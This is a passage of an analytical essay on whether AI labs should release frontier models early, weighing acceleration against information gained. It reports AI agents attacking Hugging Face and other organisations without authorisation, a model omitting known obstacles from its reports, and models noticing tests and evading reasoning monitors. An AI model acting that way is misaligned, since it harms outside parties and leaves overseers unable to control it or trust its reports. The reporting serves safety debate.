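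| Wide sale | Large | Strong | Anyone can try the model | The laboratory sees real use and misuse on a large scale |

In an online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 essay on AI safety, one commenter ranked five options from least to most by how much they speed up AI: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and selling it. The ranking made sense in 2023, when a model kept inside a company did little to speed up progress. AI systems now do part of the research, so a secret model can speed up progress even if it is never sold.

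Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI could not have prevented the attack by keeping the model from customers.

Investors can react to a demonstration even when there is no new product to try. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in November 2026. The essay was about slowing AI down, but in it Amodei wrote that his company was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had made this faster.

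A laboratory learns much more from a limited release that lasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced in September 2026 that a few organisations would get the model first and that paying subscribers would follow "over the coming days". A few days are enough to find obvious faults, but not to learn how people misuse a model once they know it well. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for longer, offering it only to selected organisations in spring 2026. A longer restriction is most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. It need not cost much revenue if the company has other good models to sell, and Anthropic's sales still grew rapidly that spring.

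### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT came out, but did not offer the model to the public until March 2023.

That same month, Anthropic wrote that it had delayed releasing Claude to use it for safety research first, and that it was now releasing the model because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It believed that some dangers would appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods worked only on large ones. Its researchers therefore needed a model near the frontier, but they could do this work without customers.

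Amodei gave a more dramatic account in a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. A couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were. Once someone else had released one, Anthropic considered the race begun and felt free to join. Amodei thought the world had "probably" gained a few months and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

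The two accounts could both be true, since a company that wants to avoid a race has a reason to keep its model for research. But Amodei spoke more than three years later, when Anthropic was competing for customers and employees partly on its reputation for caution. The 2023 explanation dates from the time of the decision and gives a less flattering reason, although Anthropic also had an interest in people believing it.

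### What the delay achieved

Holding Claude back could postpone the race only until another company released a similar product. Suppose Anthropic had needed until early September 2022 to turn Claude into a public chatbot. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the delay would have postponed the race by at most three months. It would have delayed advanced AI by less than that, because faster progress later would have made up some of the lost time.

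Even an estimate of three months may be too high. Anthropic might have sold Claude only to software developers, as OpenAI had done with its earlier models, which attracted little public attention. But if Claude had become as popular as ChatGPT, its launch could have started the same rush of investment.

Anthropic waited another three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch to release its own model. The delay probably slowed the race very little, because Google and Microsoft were already responding to OpenAI, but it gave Anthropic more time to study and improve the model.

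Secrecy may also have failed. One participant in the 2023 discussion said that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI employees. He guessed, giving it only a 30 per cent chance, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration. This fits the press report that OpenAI released ChatGPT for fear that a competitor would upstage it, though the competitor may not have been Anthropic. If the guess is right, the leak gave OpenAI a reason to hurry without informing the public.

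Another participant pointed out that knowing something is possible is often most of what others need to know to reproduce it, though this is less true of a model that depends on an unusual trick.

The commercial cost of Anthropic's delay turned out to be smaller than it looked in 2023. By autumn 2026 its revenue run rate was well above OpenAI's, so a laboratory can evidently lose the first consumer market and still succeed. But Anthropic could not have known this in 2022, and a company with less patient investors might not have survived the wait.

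### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Several people who spoke with Amodei in Anthropic's early years believed the company had a policy of not leading the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood it as a commitment. The essayist Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation in October 2022 that led him to conclude that Anthropic would train models at or near the frontier for safety research, but sell only its second-best ones and wait for others to release something better first.

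Anthropic's early releases fit this description. In 2023, Claude 2 could read longer texts than its competitors but was weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as the best model available. It barely beat GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but later Claude models have clearly led the field at times.

Critics regard this as a broken promise. Some Anthropic employees have replied that the company never made an explicit commitment and only described its priorities at the time. The evidence for the promise is mostly people's memories of private conversations. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic committed to being "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which does not rule out releasing the best model. But if several well-informed people independently formed the same mistaken impression, Anthropic at least communicated badly, and it could have corrected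 them publicly when it began to compete for the lead.

Whoever is right, an informal policy like this does little to slow a race. OpenAI could not check whether Anthropic was withholding a better model or when it would drop the policy, so OpenAI had no reason to wait. The policy mattered most before ChatGPT, because once several companies were competing, one more leading model added less pressure. Claude 3 may still have hurried OpenAI, as simeon_c believed.

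### The case for releasing early

OpenAI made the best-known argument for early release in its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems so that people, institutions and governments could get used to AI gradually and put rules in place. OpenAI would learn from how people used each system and correct its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low. It also argued that developing AGI sooner could make the final stages slower and safer, because fewer unused chips would be available for a sudden jump in capabilities.

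OpenAI was once more cautious, and in 2019 it initially withheld its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. In March 2025 it wrote that this approach made sense if AGI would arrive in one sudden step, but that it now expected a continuous series of improving systems. It had therefore become more confident in gradual release. The 2023 essay had also allowed for becoming more cautious if deployment became too dangerous.

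Real use can reveal what a laboratory's own tests miss. Millions of people try requests that no tester would think of, and some work hard to get around the safeguards. Evidence from real use matters more as models learn to recognise tests. OpenAI measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra was also good at noticing when it was being tested, so its perfect score may not predict how it behaves outside tests.

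That test is also a counterexample to the strongest version of OpenAI's argument. OpenAI designed it after the Hugging Face attack, so the company learned one of its most important safety lessons from a model's behaviour in an internal test rather than from customers. Laboratories can learn a lot without selling anything if they watch their own models closely.

Christiano estimated that sharing capability information brings 5 to 10 times as much benefit as harm, but he was defending the publication of test results, not early sales. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security, and may wrongly assume that a model cannot recognise a test or get around human control. Governments also react mainly to dangerous capabilities, so they need to know about them. He thought a realistic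 improvement in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

A wide release could have a much worse ratio of benefit to harm than publishing test results. If it speeds up AI ten times as much but teaches people only twice as much, the benefit falls from 5–10 times the harm to 1–2 times. Christiano had also helped start the team whose testing he was defending.

### Less time to use what people learn

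The main objection to early release is that it leaves people too little time to act on what they learn. A company releases a model partly to find its faults, but sales then fund a more powerful one. Rivals respond, and researchers have to study the successor before they have understood the first model.

Some of Anthropic's readers made this argument in 2023. One feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded by people concerned about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other. Another thought Anthropic should stop scaling up and work out which abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. She saw little reason to expect Anthropic to explain and control larger models if it could not do so with existing ones.

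Amodei (2026) disagrees about the timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for safety research and thinks that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

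If he is right, the early releases took away little useful research time directly, but they helped create an industry in which slowing down is now very hard. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure because the company has to pay for its compute whether or not it has a new model to sell.

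Competition can also spread good practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Amodei says that when new employees told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies usually became much more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts that this can happen, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to do the same. He argues that a company in second place could set an equally good example on safety while putting less pressure on the leader.

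### What outsiders lose through secrecy

A laboratory could avoid both the publicity and the customers by developing its models in secret. But outsiders may then judge AI by the public models while the company already uses much better ones. Governments may not prepare, other researchers cannot look for faults, and worried employees have little public evidence to point to.

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days, which mainly gave testers more time. If a company now uses its newest model to develop the next one, a delay that long could leave the public one model generation behind the company.

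Secrecy may also keep the wrong people uninformed, because it is much easier to hide AI development from legislators and the public than from rival laboratories. Opponents of secret development compare it to the Manhattan Project, which the American government hid from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Rival laboratories have experts who can interpret rumours, and they can hire employees who know the secret.

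Some safety researchers have proposed giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally. This would provide warning without a commercial launch. Critics replied that the results would show rivals which research is promising and help them raise money. Rivals might also distil the models. A rule for all companies would affect competitors equally, but it could still speed up the whole field. But laboratories that expected to lose their secrets might invest less in finding new methods.

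Regular reports from trusted evaluators might provide most of the same warning while revealing less. Readers of METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic had to trust METR about the evidence that the company removed, but without the study they would have had only Anthropic's word.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, it provided a test of what holding back a model can achieve. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, while it was trying to raise money and just before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

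Before letting more employees use GPT-6.2 Astra for programming, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened the public version's limits on risky cybersecurity requests. As a result, GPT-6.2 Astra is less helpful than GPT-6 Astra even with some permitted security work.

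The limits were justified. In an internal test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but it did not break into any fully protected target.

The new model's behaviour improved less clearly. In the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions. But it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of noticing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the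 report doesn't show how much of the original problem the delay solved.

OpenAI may have lost customers because of the delay. Its share of spending on OpenRouter fell during the autumn. But developers also liked GPT-6.2 less once it came out, and Anthropic had released a strong competitor in September, so the delay may not have caused the drop.

OpenAI also paused its most advanced training in September, after an internal research model gained limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with internet access blocked for frontier training, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, still found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A later public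 launch would not have protected those organisations from models in training and internal use.

### Proposals to pace development

By September 2026 even the leading competitors agreed that AI development should slow down, though ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that acting on this was harder. Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter because a company can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody checks it.

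*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this up on 30 November with five principles for legislation and several steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

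Postponing pretraining by six weeks may delay the finished model by less than that, because smaller research projects continue and Anthropic can start in January with better methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, six weeks of research would let the company get about 14 per cent more out of the same chips. The gain may be smaller, since many of the people who develop these methods have moved to safety work.

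Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. Whether frontier development slows down depends on what the other laboratories do, as it did in 2022. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, employees may not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable, but they may use it for safety work once it has passed internal checks. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it.

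How much research time a laboratory loses by waiting depends on the length of the wait and on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one doubles the speed of its research. During a 14-day wait, research continues at half the new speed, so the laboratory loses the equivalent of 7 days, or about 6 per cent of the cycle. With a 90-day wait, it loses 45 days, or 38 per cent. If the new model speeds up research by only a tenth, a 90-day wait loses the laboratory about 8 days.

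Amodei's legislation would also address the lack of warning about secret models. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, not only before releasing it to the public. They would have to report serious incidents, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would rather set such limits by capability than cap compute, but he leaves the thresholds to an agency. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, which the company could end.

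The proposals drew criticism from both sides. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control and has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, worries that officials could abuse their power over AI and that established companies would write the rules to keep out newcomers. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would protect small start-ups but not those that grow large enough to compete with Anthropic.

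### Weighing lost time against information

Releasing a model early is wise when the benefit of what people learn from it outweighs the harm of speeding up AI progress. Suppose, hypothetically, that selling a model widely brings AI progress forward by 30 days, and what people learn from it is as useful as 10 extra days of safety work at today's pace. Releasing the same model to a few experts brings progress forward by only 5 days, and what people learn is as useful as 7 extra days.

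Part of the lost time may come back later through payback. Christiano guessed that half of it would, and that a day when AI is very powerful would be worth about twice as much for safety as a day in 2023. The calculation is:

**net benefit = information gained − days lost × (1 − payback × value of a later day)**

With Christiano's two guesses, the last bracket is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The acceleration then causes no net loss, so any useful information makes the release worthwhile. The table shows the net benefit, in days of present safety work, when one assumption is changed at a time.

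| Assumptions | Wide sale | Release to a few |
|---|---|---|
| Payback of 0.5, a later day worth 2 | +10 | +7 |
| A later day worth 3 | +25 | +9.5 |
| A later day worth only 1 | −5 | +4.5 |
| Payback of 0.2 | −8 | +4 |
| Payback of −0.5 | −50 | −3 |
| Rivals cut safety work for a year, by 5% after a wide sale or 1% after a limited release | −8 | +3 |

Selling widely does better under favourable assumptions, but small changes to them make it harmful. The limited release gives up a little of the benefit but depends much less on the assumptions.

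Payback is the most important assumption about time. Christiano's figure of 0.5 was for language-model agents, but he expected a figure well below zero for chips, which are the main thing that sales pay for. So if a successful product leads suppliers to build new factories, the fifth row may be closer to the truth than the first. If the laboratory only rents existing chips from a competitor, the loss should be much smaller.

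A much higher value for information would reverse every negative result in the table. With a payback of 0.5, bringing progress forward by 30 days makes advanced AI arrive 15 days earlier. If what people learned were worth five times that, or 75 days, even the fifth row would come out at +15. But only information that people could not get more easily should count. If published test results and a limited release would provide most of it, only the rest counts as a benefit of the wide sale.

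If a rival is about to release a similar model, a company's own release may cause only a third of the acceleration it otherwise would, but it probably also provides only a third of the new information. The harm and the benefit shrink by the same proportion, so whichever was larger is still larger. The rival's plans change whether deploying early is wise only if they affect one more than the other, for example because the company would publish its safety findings and the rival would not.

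The date matters as well. In 2023 Christiano could reasonably expect later days to be worth more, because models were still weak and few people worked on safety. If today's models are already as useful for safety research as Amodei believes, a day in 2028 may be worth little more than a day now. The third row would then apply, and the case for selling a new frontier model early would be weaker in 2026 than when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
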